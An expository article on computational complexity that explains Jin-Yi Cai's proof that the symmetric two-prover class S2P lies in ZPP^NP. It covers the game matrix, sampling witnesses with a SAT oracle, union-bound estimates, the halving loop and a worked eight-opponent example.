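# Cai's theorem that S2P is contained in ZPP^NP: deciding a two-prover game by sampling witnesses

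## The game, the judge and the statement of the theorem

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions by the resources an algorithm needs to answer them. The class S2P, or symmetric polynomial time, consists of the questions that a fast, deterministic judge can settle after reading two strings, one from a prover who argues for "yes" and one from a prover who argues for "no". The provers have unlimited computing power, and neither sees the other's string before submitting their own. In 2001 Jin-Yi Cai proved that a randomized algorithm that never gives a wrong answer can decide every question in S2P without the provers, provided it can consult a device that recognises satisfiable logical formulas. This result is written S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP.

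### Polynomial time, NP and the SAT oracle

We call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A language is a set of strings, the inputs whose answer is "yes". Deciding a language L means determining, for any string x, whether x belongs to L. P is the class of languages that deterministic algorithms can decide in polynomial time.

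NP is the class of languages whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast algorithm can check. More exactly, L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time check C such that x belongs to L exactly when C(x, w) = 1 for some string w of length polynomial in the length of x. Such a w is called a certificate. The definition doesn't include a way to find w, and searching through all strings of length n can take 2^n trials. It also doesn't require "no" answers to have short proofs. The languages whose "no" answers have short checkable proofs form the class coNP.

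The standard problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a Boolean formula, built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes it true. SAT is important because of Cook's theorem, by which an efficient algorithm can translate any polynomial-time check on strings of length n into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some string passes the check. One can read the string off any satisfying assignment.

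An oracle is an imaginary device that answers membership questions about one fixed language, always correctly and in a single step. We give an algorithm a SAT oracle to measure how much difficulty remains when satisfiability can be decided in one step. By Cook's theorem, this is equivalent to giving it an NP oracle. The algorithm can then answer any question of the form "is there a string of length n that passes this fast check?" with one query. It can also answer "do all strings of length n pass it?" with one query, by asking whether some string fails and reversing the answer.

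The oracle answers only yes or no, but SAT is self-reducible, which means those answers are enough to find a solution. For example, the oracle answers yes when asked whether (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) is satisfiable. It answers yes again with a set to false, so a stays false. With b also set to false, the clause (a or b) fails and the answer is no, so b must be true. With c then set to false, the answer is yes, and the assignment is complete. This takes four queries for three variables, and m + 1 queries for m variables. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes the general procedure as a binary search for the certificate that comes first in dictionary order. The procedure therefore never finds the formula's other satisfying assignment, in which a is true, b is false and c is true. One step of Cai's proof needs random solutions, so it has to get them another way.

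### Zero error, and questions with two quantifiers

BPP, the usual class for fast randomized algorithms, allows a small probability of a wrong answer, but ZPP, zero-error probabilistic polynomial time, allows none. A ZPP algorithm tosses coins, halts within polynomial time and outputs "yes", "no" or "don't know". A "yes" or "no" is always right, and on every input the probability of "don't know" is at most 1/2. The 1/2 is a convention, since twenty independent runs all end in "don't know" with probability below one in a million. Rerunning the algorithm until it gives a definite answer yields an algorithm that is always right and runs in polynomial time on average. ZPP^NP is the class of languages that a ZPP algorithm with a SAT oracle can decide.

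Questions with two quantifiers lie above NP. The answer to a Σ2 question is yes exactly when there is a y such that a fast check C(x, y, z) succeeds for every z, where y and z have polynomial length. For a Π2 question, the answer is yes exactly when for every z there is a y such that the check succeeds. Whether a given circuit has a smaller equivalent is a Σ2 question, because some smaller circuit must agree with the original on all inputs. The complement of a Σ2 language is a Π2 language, and vice versa.

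Σ2 and Π2 make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP make up the first, and each level above the second adds one more alternating quantifier. Most complexity theorists believe that the levels are all different. If Σ2 equals Π2, then all higher levels equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

### The game as a matrix

Fix a polynomial-time predicate V(x, y, z), the judge. On input x the prover for "yes" submits a string y, the witness, and the prover for "no" submits a string z, the opponent. If V(x, y, z) = 1, y beats z; if V(x, y, z) = 0, z beats y. There are no draws. Both strings have the same length n, polynomial in the length of x, and padding makes up the difference where one side needs fewer bits. A language L is in S2P if some such V meets two conditions:

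- if x is in L, there is a y that beats every z;
- if x is not in L, there is a z that beats every y.

A string that beats everything the other side could submit is irrefutable.

Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), compares the provers to two lawyers who hand in written arguments without seeing each other's. He prefers to think of the class as a matrix, though, and the proof is easiest to follow that way. For a fixed x, give every possible witness a row and every possible opponent a column, and enter the judge's verdict where they meet. With n = 2 the matrix for some input might look like this:

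| | z = 00 | z = 01 | z = 10 | z = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The row for 10 is all ones, so 10 is an irrefutable witness and the input is a "yes" input. A "no" input has a column of all zeros. For n = 100 the matrix has about 10^30 rows and as many columns, too many to write down, but V computes any single entry quickly.

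Many matrices have neither an all-ones row nor an all-zeros column. The smallest example is the two-by-two identity matrix, where every row contains a zero and every column contains a one, so whoever moves second wins. The definition of S2P excludes such games. A predicate V defines a language in the class only if, for every x, the matrix has an all-ones row or an all-zeros column. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, one of the two papers that introduced the class, call S2P a promise class because its conditions for "yes" and "no" are not complements of each other.

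No matrix can have both. Suppose the row of y0 is all ones and the column of z0 is all zeros. They cross at the entry V(x, y0, z0), which would have to be 1 and 0 at once. It follows that an irrefutable witness proves x to be in L, for if x were outside L the definition would supply an irrefutable opponent too. As Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, points out, the two conditions therefore hold in both directions:

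x ∈ L if and only if ∃y ∀z V(x, y, z) = 1

x ∉ L if and only if ∃z ∀y V(x, y, z) = 0

The equivalence for x ∈ L is an exists-forall statement, so L is in Σ2. Negating both sides of the equivalence for x ∉ L gives

x ∈ L if and only if ∀z ∃y V(x, y, z) = 1,

and so L is in Π2 as well. Hence S2P ⊆ Σ2 ∩ Π2. In any matrix an all-ones row guarantees that every column contains a one, while the converse can fail, as it does in the two-by-two example. In an S2P game the converse holds, and it makes no difference which side commits first. Cai puts it this way: S2P consists of precisely those languages in Σ2 ∩ Π2 for which a single predicate demonstrates membership in both.

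### How much the game can decide

Every NP language L is in S2P, because the judge can ignore one of the provers. Let C be an NP check for L, and let V(x, y, z) = C(x, y). If x is in L, any certificate y wins against every z. If x is not in L, no y passes the check, so every z wins against every y. Similarly, a judge who ignores y shows that every coNP language is in S2P.

Russell and Sundaram proved that S2P also contains P^NP, the class of languages that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm decides with a SAT oracle. In their proof, the judge compares the two provers' submissions. Suppose the algorithm D decides L with the oracle's help. Each prover submits a complete record of D's run on x, with every formula D asks about, the oracle's answer, and a satisfying assignment wherever the answer is "satisfiable". The judge has no oracle and cannot check the answers directly. But D is deterministic,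 so the runs in two well-formed records are identical until the oracle's answers to the same query differ. At that query, one record has "satisfiable" with an assignment and the other has "unsatisfiable". The judge tests the assignment. If it satisfies the formula, the prover who supplied it wins, and otherwise the other prover wins. If the answers never differ, the judge adopts the common result. A prover who submits a malformed record loses, and if both do, the judge may rule either way. The true record is therefore irrefutable for whichever side is right.

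Russell and Sundaram used a more general form of this argument, in which the oracle itself may be an S2P language. They also showed that S2P contains BPP and MA. In MA, an all-powerful prover sends one message and a randomized verifier checks it.

### Where the question came from

Canetti, in *More on BPP and the Polynomial-time Hierarchy* (1996), and Russell and Sundaram, whose journal version appeared in 1998, independently defined S2P. According to Cai, they all wanted to sharpen a theorem of Michael Sipser and Clemens Lautemann that places BPP in Σ2 ∩ Π2. Russell and Sundaram also cite as motivation a question from Uriel Feige about interactive proofs in which the provers do not have full access to each other's strategies. S2P is the version of these proofs with no interaction.

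In Canetti's definition, both provers instead argue for the correct answer, and on every input each has a string that makes the judge output it whatever the other submits. We can turn the game above into Canetti's by prefixing each string with a bit for the answer it supports. If the bits agree, the judge outputs that answer. If they differ, the judge runs V with the "yes" string as y and the "no" string as z. Either prover can then guarantee the correct output by submitting the correct bit followed by the irrefutable string.

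The relation of S2P to the other classes near the second level of the hierarchy remained unclear. Oded Goldreich and David Zuckerman surveyed these classes in 1997. In their diagram, as Cai recounts, the letter X stood for both S2P and ZPP^NP, because every containment proved for one, upward or downward, also held for the other. They remarked that the relation between the two was unknown. Cai proved one direction, that S2P is contained in ZPP^NP, in a report of April 2001, and the journal version followed in 2007.

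Whether S2P also contains ZPP^NP was still open when *A Note on Zero Error Algorithms Having Oracle Access* (2005) proved the containment for zero-error algorithms that make only one oracle query. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, still call Cai's theorem the best known upper bound on S2P. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, have since proved an upper bound through approximate counting, but nobody knows how it compares with ZPP^NP. S2P is of interest partly because of its role in circuit complexity, since for every fixed k it contains a language without circuits of size n^k.

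The theorem also helped with a question that Russell and Sundaram had left open. They suspected that S2P is strictly smaller than Σ2 ∩ Π2, and constructed an oracle relative to which the two classes differ, though only for machines that use the oracle in a restricted way. Computational Complexity reports an oracle, due to Harry Buhrman and Fortnow, that separates ZPP^NP from Σ2 ∩ Π2. Since S2P is contained in ZPP^NP, the same oracle separates S2P from Σ2 ∩ Π2, with no restriction on the machines. This does not prove that the classes differ without an oracle, but it does mean that no argument that holds relative to every oracle could show them equal.

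### The theorem, and why it is not obvious

Cai's theorem in full: for every language L in S2P there is a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle that, given x, outputs "yes", "no" or "don't know", is never wrong, and outputs "don't know" only with small probability. The judge V is part of the algorithm. No prover sends it anything. Together with the result on P^NP this gives

P^NP ⊆ S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP,

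so the lower and upper bounds on the power of the game differ only in whether the machine may toss coins.

Cai's algorithm decides the game without finding an irrefutable string. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, gives evidence that finding one is harder. A single query can check a candidate y, since y is irrefutable exactly when the answer to "is there a z with V(x, y, z) = 0?" is no. But searching the rows one by one can take 2^n queries, and if only one row is all ones, a polynomial number of random rows will almost certainly miss it. Self-reducibility would build y bit by bit if the oracle could answer "is there a y beginning with 0 such that V(x, y, z) = 1 for all z?". This is an exists-forall question, however, and a SAT query can express only the "exists". If every exists-forall question could be translated into one SAT query, Σ2 would equal NP and the polynomial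 hierarchy would collapse.

Even with more queries and random coins, a method that worked for all exists-forall questions would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, because ZPP^NP lies inside Σ2 ∩ Π2, and if it contained all of Σ2, then Σ2 would equal Π2. A proof of Cai's theorem therefore has to use S2P's guarantee that on a "no" instance a single opponent beats every witness. An ordinary Σ2 question guarantees only that each witness loses to some opponent, which may depend on the witness.

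## Finding one witness that beats almost every opponent

Cai's algorithm collects witnesses one at a time, and each new witness should beat at least half of the opponents still in play. In the first round, every string of length n is in play. The algorithm draws m opponents z1, ..., zm independently and uniformly at random, and asks the NP oracle whether some witness y beats all of them. If so, it finds such a y with further queries. When m is somewhat larger than n, this y almost certainly beats at least half of all 2^n opponents, although the algorithm has compared it with only m of them.

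Cai instead starts with an arbitrary witness, such as the string of n zeros, and draws only from the opponents that beat it. The argument also works if we start with no witness, and the first draw is then trivial because n coin tosses produce a uniformly random string.

Suppose the algorithm draws the opponents 00 and 10 from the four-by-four matrix in the previous section. Only the row for 10 has a one in both columns, so the answer to the query is yes and the search returns 10, the irrefutable witness. Now suppose it draws 01 and 11. The rows for 10 and 11 both have ones in both columns, and a search that tries 1 before 0 at each bit returns 11. That witness loses to 00 and 10, the two opponents the algorithm did not draw. Two draws are too few to rule this out, and the rest of the argument is about how many are enough.

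### One query for the whole sample

The algorithm asks the oracle whether there is a y of length n such that

V(x, y, z1) = 1 and V(x, y, z2) = 1 and ... and V(x, y, zm) = 1.

Now x and the opponents are fixed, so y is the only unknown. Checking a proposed y takes m runs of the judge V, which is polynomial time if m is polynomial. By Cook's theorem, the algorithm can therefore write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some y passes this check. The formula is about m times as long as the formula for one run of V.

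Neither of the more direct questions can be put to the oracle this way. Asking for a y that beats all 2^n opponents is an exists-forall question. Asking for a y that beats at least half of them requires counting ones in a row of length 2^n, even for one given y. Chakaravarthy and Roy (2008), in *Finding Irrefutable Certificates for S_2^p via Arthur and Merlin*, call this a PP query. PP is the class of questions about whether a majority of exponentially many strings pass a fast check, and complexity theorists believe it is much harder than NP. To find a y that beats at least half of the opponents without counting, the algorithm samples a short list of opponents and asks the oracle for a y that beats all of those.

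If the answer is "yes", self-reducibility recovers such a y with one more query per bit, so the step takes 101 queries when n = 100. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* (Goldreich and Zuckerman, 1997) uses the same step to prove that MA is contained in ZPP^NP.

### How many opponents to draw

A witness is bad if it loses to more than a fraction δ of all opponents. Cai uses the word for δ = 1/2. A bad witness y beats a random opponent with probability less than 1 − δ. The m opponents are drawn independently, so y beats all of them with probability less than (1 − δ)^m.

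This bound applies to a y chosen before the draw, but the algorithm chooses y after the draw, because y beats the sample. For example, suppose that n = 100 and that nearly all of the 2^100 witnesses lose to just over half of the opponents. Each of these witnesses beats 20 random opponents with probability about 2^−20, so on average about 2^80 of them beat the whole sample, and the search may return any of those.

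The remedy is to bound the probability that even one bad witness beats the sample. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. There are at most 2^n bad witnesses, and therefore

Pr[some bad y beats all of z1, ..., zm] ≤ 2^n · (1 − δ)^m.

Since 1 − δ ≤ e^(−δ), the right-hand side is at most 2^n · e^(−δm). To bring this down to a chosen failure probability η, take logarithms and solve for m:

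m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / δ.

With this many draws, the probability is at least 1 − η that every bad witness loses to at least one opponent in the sample. In that case, any y that beats the whole sample is not bad. This is true however the search picks among the witnesses that pass, so always getting the first in dictionary order does no harm here. The union bound doesn't require the rows of the matrix to be independent, and nothing so far has used the guarantee that defines S2P, so the bound on bad witnesses holds for every matrix of zeros and ones.

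The same formula is a basic result of machine learning theory. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton lecture course, consider an algorithm that picks, from a finite set H, a rule that fits m random training examples. If m is at least (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. Witnesses correspond to rules and opponents to examples, with |H| = 2^n. Their ε is the δ used here, and their δ is the η used here. They also give a shorter "proof" without the ln|H| term and explain that it fails because it treats the chosen rule as if it had been fixed before the examples were drawn. In the game, the same mistake would lead us to conclude that 20 draws are enough.

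When n = 100, η = 1/1000 and δ = 1/2, using (1/2)^m directly gives a better bound than rounding it up to e^(−m/2). The condition becomes 2^(100 − m) ≤ 1/1000, which 110 draws satisfy, while the general formula gives 153. With δ = 1% instead, the rounding hardly matters, and it takes about 7,600 draws to find a witness that beats at least 99% of the opponents.

When δ = 1/2, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only 10 more draws. With 2n = 200 draws, each bad witness passes with probability below 2^−200, so by the union bound over 2^100 witnesses, the probability that any bad witness passes is below 2^−100. These are the error bounds in Cai's proof, 2^(−2n) for each bad witness and 2^(−n) for all of them together.

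The number of draws, m, grows in proportion to 1/δ. A witness that beats every opponent would require δ below 2^−100, and the formula then gives about 10^32 draws, which is more than the number of opponents. Sampling is therefore practical for finding a witness that beats 99% or 99.9% of opponents, but not for finding an irrefutable one.

The number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of witnesses and does not depend on the number of opponents. Doubling n to 200 squares the number of witnesses but raises the number of draws only from 110 to 210. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved the same dependence for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can do nearly as well as possible by choosing at random from a list of strategies whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the number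 of strategies open to the other player. To prove this, they also draw the list at random and add up the failure probabilities over everything the other player might do.

A sample of only 7,600 is enough for 1% precision because the step accepts only a witness that beats every sampled opponent. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, uses a similar step for games in which neither side is guaranteed an irrefutable string. That step looks for the y that beats the most sampled opponents, so the sample has to estimate every witness's share of wins to within some margin σ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, bounds the failure probability by 2 · 2^n · e^(−2mσ²). For n = 100, σ = 1% and η = 1/1000, that takes about 385,000 draws. An S2P game needs fewer because on a "yes"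 input some witness always has a perfect score, and if no witness has one, the answer is "no".

### What "no" proves and "yes" does not

Suppose the oracle answers that no y beats all of z1, ..., zm. An irrefutable witness would beat every opponent, including these m, so none exists. By the definition of S2P, x is then a "no" input, and the algorithm can output "no" and stop. An unrepresentative sample may let a bad witness through, but it can't cause a wrong "no", because on a "yes" input the answer to this query is yes for every sample.

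Chakaravarthy and Roy call such a sample *collectively irrefutable*, meaning that every witness loses to at least one opponent in it, even if no single opponent in it beats every witness. In an S2P game, one side is guaranteed to have an irrefutable string, so if every witness loses to some opponent, the other side must have one. Without that guarantee, the sample doesn't show that any single opponent beats every witness. In the two-by-two identity matrix, for example, a sample containing both columns gets the answer "no", although neither column is all zeros.

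A "yes" from the oracle does not determine the correct answer, even when the witness it leads to beats almost every opponent. For example, if a matrix has zeros in the column of one opponent z0 and ones everywhere else, each witness beats 2^n − 1 of the 2^n opponents. But z0 beats every witness, so z0 is irrefutable and the correct answer is "no".

The language L of unsatisfiable formulas, which is in coNP, gives simple examples of such games. The judge ignores y and rules for the opponent exactly when z satisfies the formula. A formula over 100 variables with a single satisfying assignment z0 gives the matrix just described. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the matrix is all ones and the correct answer is "yes". The two matrices differ in one column out of 2^100, so unless the algorithm draws z0, the step runs identically on both and returns the same witness. The chance of drawing z0 is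 below 10^−28 with 110 draws and just under 10^−24 with a million. An algorithm that output "yes" whenever it found a strong witness would therefore be wrong on the satisfiable formula almost every time.

The union bound still holds in this example. It guarantees a witness that beats at least half of the opponents, and the step found one that beats all but one of them. But the share of opponents a witness beats doesn't show which side has the irrefutable string. It can also mislead in the other direction. If L is the language of satisfiable formulas and the judge ignores z, a formula with one satisfying assignment gives a matrix with a single row of ones and zeros everywhere else. All but one of the witnesses lose to every opponent, yet the correct answer is "yes". The step works well here because only the irrefutable witness beats any opponent, so the search finds it after a single draw.

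One round would nearly decide the question if S2P had a promise like that of the class MA. If the correct answer is "no", an MA verifier rejects each message w from the prover for at least half of the possible coin sequences. Goldreich and Zuckerman draw 2n coin sequences and ask the oracle for a w that the verifier accepts on all of them. They call w good if the verifier accepts it on at least two thirds of all possible sequences. By the union bound, the probability that some w that isn't good passes is at most 2^n · (2/3)^(2n) = (8/9)^n, which is below one in 100,000 for n = 100. On a "no" input no w is good, so the oracle almost always finds none and the machine outputs "no". If the oracle returns a w, the machine tests it with one more query, which never confirms a w on a "no" input. The machine outputs "yes" if the test succeeds and "don't know" otherwise.

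The definition of S2P doesn't guarantee this. On a "no" input, every witness loses to some opposing string, but there may be only one such string among the 2^n.

A "yes" does narrow the set of opponents that could be irrefutable. Let y be the witness the algorithm has found. If the correct answer is "no", the irrefutable opponent beats every witness, including y, so it must be among the survivors, the opponents that y does not beat. With probability at least 1 − η, the survivors make up at most half of all opponents. For the formula with one satisfying assignment, z0 is the only survivor, and the algorithm can find it with about a hundred oracle queries. In general many survivors remain, and the algorithm has to repeat the step on them. It must then sample only from the survivors, because a sample from all 2^n strings could consist almost entirely of opponents that y already beats.

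## The main loop: collecting witnesses until the game is decided

Cai's algorithm keeps a list of witnesses and adds at most one in each round. We write Y_k for the list when it has k members, and Z(Y_k) for the survivors, the opponents that beat all k of them:

Z(Y_k) = {z : V(x, y, z) = 0 for every y in Y_k}

The algorithm stores the list of witnesses but not the survivors, which may number close to 2^n early in a run. Chakaravarthy and Roy represent such a set by a small circuit that runs the judge on z against each witness in the list. This check is fast as long as k is polynomial, so a single SAT query can determine whether any opponent survives. A single query can also determine whether any survivor begins with 0, or whether there is a survivor other than five given ones.

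### The algorithm step by step

All logarithms here are to base 2. On input x, the algorithm does the following.

1. Set k = 1 and let Y_1 contain one arbitrary witness, such as the string of n zeros.
2. Ask the oracle whether any opponent survives. If none does, output "yes" and stop.
3. Find survivors one after another until there are no more or until n² + 1 have turned up.
4. If there are at most n² survivors, ask about each of them whether any witness beats it. If some survivor loses to no witness, output "no". If every survivor loses to some witness, output "yes". Stop in either case.
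5. If there are more than n² survivors and k is greater than n − 2 log n, output "don't know" and stop. Otherwise draw a random sample Z' of the survivors. If the drawing fails, output "don't know" and stop.
6. Ask whether any witness beats every opponent in Z'. If none does, output "no" and stop.
7. Otherwise find such a witness y*, add it to the list to form Y_{k+1}, increase k by 1 and return to step 2.

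Cai takes n to be a power of 2, which makes log n a whole number. The proof leaves the limit on k in step 5 implicit, but the algorithm needs such a limit to halt in polynomial time on every sequence of coin tosses.

The algorithm uses randomness only to draw the sample. Drawing from the survivors is harder than drawing from all 2^n strings, and the next section explains how to do it with hash functions. The loop needs only one property of the sampler. For any fixed set T that contains more than half of the survivors, the probability that the sample contains no member of T is at most 2^(−2n), even if we count every failed draw as a miss.

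To find the next survivor in step 3, the algorithm searches for one that differs from those it already has. Excluding a known string takes one extra clause in the formula. For example, z differs from 101 exactly when (not z1 or z2 or not z3) is true. Finding each survivor takes up to n + 1 queries, so listing them in a single round can require roughly n³ queries, or about a billion for n = 1,024. This is polynomial, but the algorithm could avoid most of these queries by first using one larger query to check whether there are n² + 1 different survivors. This is an NP question because the strings themselves form a certificate of polynomial length. The algorithm would then have to list the survivors only once, after the answer "no".

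The algorithm decides some games without randomness, including the two matrices from the previous section that a single sampling step almost never distinguishes. One matrix has ones everywhere, so the starting witness beats every opponent and the algorithm immediately outputs "yes". The other has zeros in the column of a single opponent z0, so z0 is the only opponent the starting witness doesn't beat. The algorithm lists z0, finds that no witness beats it, and outputs "no".

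### Why each verdict is correct

On a "no" input, there is an irrefutable opponent z0 that beats every witness, so z0 belongs to Z(Y_k) no matter which witnesses are on the list. On a "yes" input, there is an irrefutable witness that beats every opponent in any sample. These two facts imply that all four verdicts are correct.

Suppose first that the algorithm outputs "yes" because no opponent survives. On a "no" input, z0 would have survived, so x must be a "yes" input. The run also produces a list Y_k that is collectively irrefutable, since every opponent loses to at least one of its k members.

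The algorithm can also output "yes" after it has listed all the survivors and found that each loses to some witness. This verdict is correct too, because on a "no" input z0 would be on the list and no witness would beat it. Here Y_k is not yet collectively irrefutable, because the listed survivors beat all of its members. We can complete it by adding, for each listed z, a witness that beats z, which takes n more queries per witness. Every non-survivor then loses to a member of Y_k, and each survivor loses to the witness added for it.

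This could add as many as n² witnesses, but one is enough. On a "yes" input, the irrefutable witness beats every listed survivor, so a search for a single y that beats them all must succeed. The y it returns need not be irrefutable, because every opponent loses to y or to some member of Y_k. For n = 1,024, the completed set has at most 1,006 members, whereas adding n² witnesses could bring it to more than a million.

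The same query could replace the individual tests in step 4. If some y beats all the listed survivors, the answer is "yes", and if none does, the answer is "no", because z0 is on the list exactly when x is a "no" input. Testing the survivors one by one takes more queries, but on a "no" input it identifies an irrefutable opponent.

The algorithm can output "no" because some listed z loses to no witness. An irrefutable witness would have to beat this z, so there isn't one, and x is a "no" input. Of the four verdicts, only this one always comes with a single irrefutable string, which is z.

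In the last case, the algorithm outputs "no" because no witness beats the sample Z'. This verdict is also correct, since an irrefutable witness would have beaten the sample, as the previous section showed. Z' is then a collectively irrefutable set of opponents, though it need not contain any opponent that is irrefutable alone. Suppose that n = 100, that 2^99 opponents survive, only one of them irrefutable, and that every witness loses to at least half of the survivors. With 110 independent uniform draws, the probability that any witness beats the sample is below one in a thousand, by the bound from the previous section. The algorithm therefore almost always outputs "no" in this round, although the chance that it has drawn the irrefutable opponent is below 10^−27.

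Anyone with a SAT oracle can check the result of the run deterministically. If the run ends with a set of witnesses, one query confirms that no opponent beats all of them, and if it ends with one or more opponents, one query confirms that no witness beats all of them. Chakaravarthy and Roy note that Cai's proof implicitly contains an algorithm for finding collectively irrefutable sets.

Without the guarantee that one side has an irrefutable string, the output can depend on the random draws. This happens on the two-by-two identity matrix if the algorithm starts from an empty list and samples in every round. If both draws in the first round land on column 1, the oracle returns row 1, and column 2 remains. In the next round row 2 beats column 2, no opponent is left, and the output is "yes". If the first two draws land on different columns, no row beats both, and the output is "no". The "yes"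 run ends with a collectively irrefutable set of rows, and the "no" run ends with such a set of columns.

### How fast the survivors disappear

The argument from the previous section still works with the current survivors in place of all 2^n opponents. A witness is now bad if it beats fewer than half of the survivors, which means that more than half of them beat it. A bad witness beats the whole sample only if the sample contains none of the survivors that beat it. By the property of the sampler, this happens with probability at most 2^(−2n). By the union bound, the probability that any bad witness beats the whole sample is at most 2^(−n).

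With probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), then, every witness that beats the sample beats at least half of the survivors. The algorithm adds one of these witnesses, y*, and so

|Z(Y_{k+1})| ≤ |Z(Y_k)| / 2.

This holds on "yes" and "no" inputs alike.

The first list leaves at most 2^n survivors. After t rounds that each halve them, at most 2^(n − t) are left. The loop can stop sampling when this number is at most n² = 2^(2 log n), so n − 2 log n rounds are enough. For n = 1,024, log n = 10, which gives 1,024 − 20 = 1,004 rounds. At most n² = 2^20 = 1,048,576 opponents then survive, and the algorithm lists them.

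The threshold saves few rounds. Without it, n halvings would leave at most one survivor, and one more round would remove that survivor or show that no witness beats it, for a total of n + 1 rounds, or 1,025 when n = 1,024. Cai's sampler uses the same threshold because its estimates apply only to sets with more than n² members. For smaller sets, it returns the whole set.

On a "no" input, each successful round makes z0 easier to find, because z0 always survives and its share of the survivors at least doubles. For n = 1,024, z0 may start as one opponent in 2^1024, far too rare to expect in a sample of polynomial size. After 1,004 halvings, it is one of at most 2^20, and the complete list of survivors includes it. The loop can also end earlier, if a sample defeats every witness.

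The algorithm could aim for more than half in each round by drawing a larger sample. With independent uniform draws, the number needed to keep the failure probability at 2^(−n) while leaving at most a fraction δ of the survivors is

m = 2n · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − δ)),

and the number of rounds is (n − 2 log n) · ln 2 / (−ln δ). For n = 1,024 and δ = 1/2, this comes to 2,048 draws in each of 1,004 rounds, about two million in total. For δ = 1%, the loop needs only 152 rounds, but each takes about 141,000 draws, for a total of about 21 million. The total is smallest when the product of ln δ and ln(1 − δ) is largest, which happens at δ = 1/2. Halving therefore uses the fewest draws, although an algorithm that spends most of its time listing survivors might still do better with fewer rounds.

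### What bad luck can cost

An unrepresentative sample may let a bad witness onto the list, and the round then removes fewer than half of the survivors. This doesn't make any later verdict wrong, because the proofs of the four verdicts don't use probability and hold for every sequence of coin tosses. Even an adversary who picked the samples couldn't make the algorithm output "yes" on a "no" input or "no" on a "yes" input. The adversary could slow the loop down until it reached the limit on rounds, by picking only opponents that are easy to beat, and the algorithm would then output "don't know".

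How likely is "don't know"? The algorithm tosses fresh coins in each round, so the bound of 2^(−n) applies whatever happened before. Adding it up over all n − 2 log n rounds gives at most

(n − 2 log n) · 2^(−n).

If every round succeeds, at most n² survivors are left when k exceeds the limit, and listing them determines the answer. For n = 1,024, the probability of "don't know" is therefore at most 1,004 · 2^−1024, which is below 10^−305, while the definition of ZPP^NP allows up to 1/2.

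We could also remove the limit and let the loop run until it reaches a verdict, repeating any drawing that fails. Bad luck would then lead to a longer run instead of "don't know". The loop would always reach a verdict eventually, because y* beats every opponent in a nonempty sample of survivors, so even the worst round removes at least one survivor. An extremely unlucky run could take exponentially many rounds, but the average number of rounds would be at most (n − 2 log n) / (1 − 2^(−n)), which for n = 1,024 is 1,004 to more than 300 decimal places.

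### A run with eight opponents

Let n = 3, so that there are eight witnesses and eight opponents. We number the opponents 1 to 8. Three of the witnesses are of interest:

| Witness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other five witnesses lose to every opponent. The row of r is all ones, so the correct answer is "yes". Since n² = 9, the algorithm as stated would never have more than n² survivors, so it would never sample. To show the loop, we ignore the threshold, start from an empty list, and sample in every round until no opponent is left or no witness beats the sample. The search returns the first suitable witness in dictionary order.

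The first round starts with all eight opponents. Suppose the algorithm draws 1, 3 and 6. Both a and r beat all three, and the search returns a because 000 comes before 111. The witness a loses to 5, 7 and 8, so these three survive.

In the second round the algorithm draws from 5, 7 and 8 only. Suppose it gets 5 and 8. Now b and r beat both, and the search returns b. Since b also beats 7, no opponent beats both a and b. The algorithm outputs "yes" and stops.

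The list {a, b} is collectively irrefutable, although a alone loses to three opponents and b alone to four. The run never found r, but finding it was unnecessary because an irrefutable opponent would have beaten both a and b, and no opponent does. Fortnow describes this outcome in terms of the matrix, saying that Cai's algorithm may eliminate every column and still leave many rows that could be the all-ones row.

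Other draws lead to the same verdict through different steps. Suppose the first round makes three independent uniform draws. The search returns a if all three are among 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which has probability (5/8)³ = 125/512, or about 24%. It returns b if all three are among 5, 6, 7 and 8 but are not all 6, which has probability 63/512, or about 12%. In the remaining 63% of cases, only r beats the sample, and the run ends after one round with r on the list.

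If b comes first, opponents 1 to 4 survive. All of them lose to a, so whichever one the algorithm draws next, the search returns a and the run ends with the same two witnesses, {a, b}. Altogether, about 37% of runs end with {a, b} and 63% with {r}. The final set depends on the coins, but every run outputs "yes".

If we set column 7 to zero in every row, the row of a stays the same, b becomes 00001101, and r becomes 11111101. Opponent 7 then beats every witness, so the correct answer changes to "no", even though r still beats the other seven opponents.

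With the same draws, the sample 1, 3 and 6 again leads to a, and opponents 5, 7 and 8 survive. The sample 5 and 8 again leads to b, but b no longer beats 7, so the third sample can contain only opponent 7. The oracle answers that no witness beats it, and the algorithm outputs "no". In this run, the collectively irrefutable set is opponent 7 alone, a single irrefutable string.

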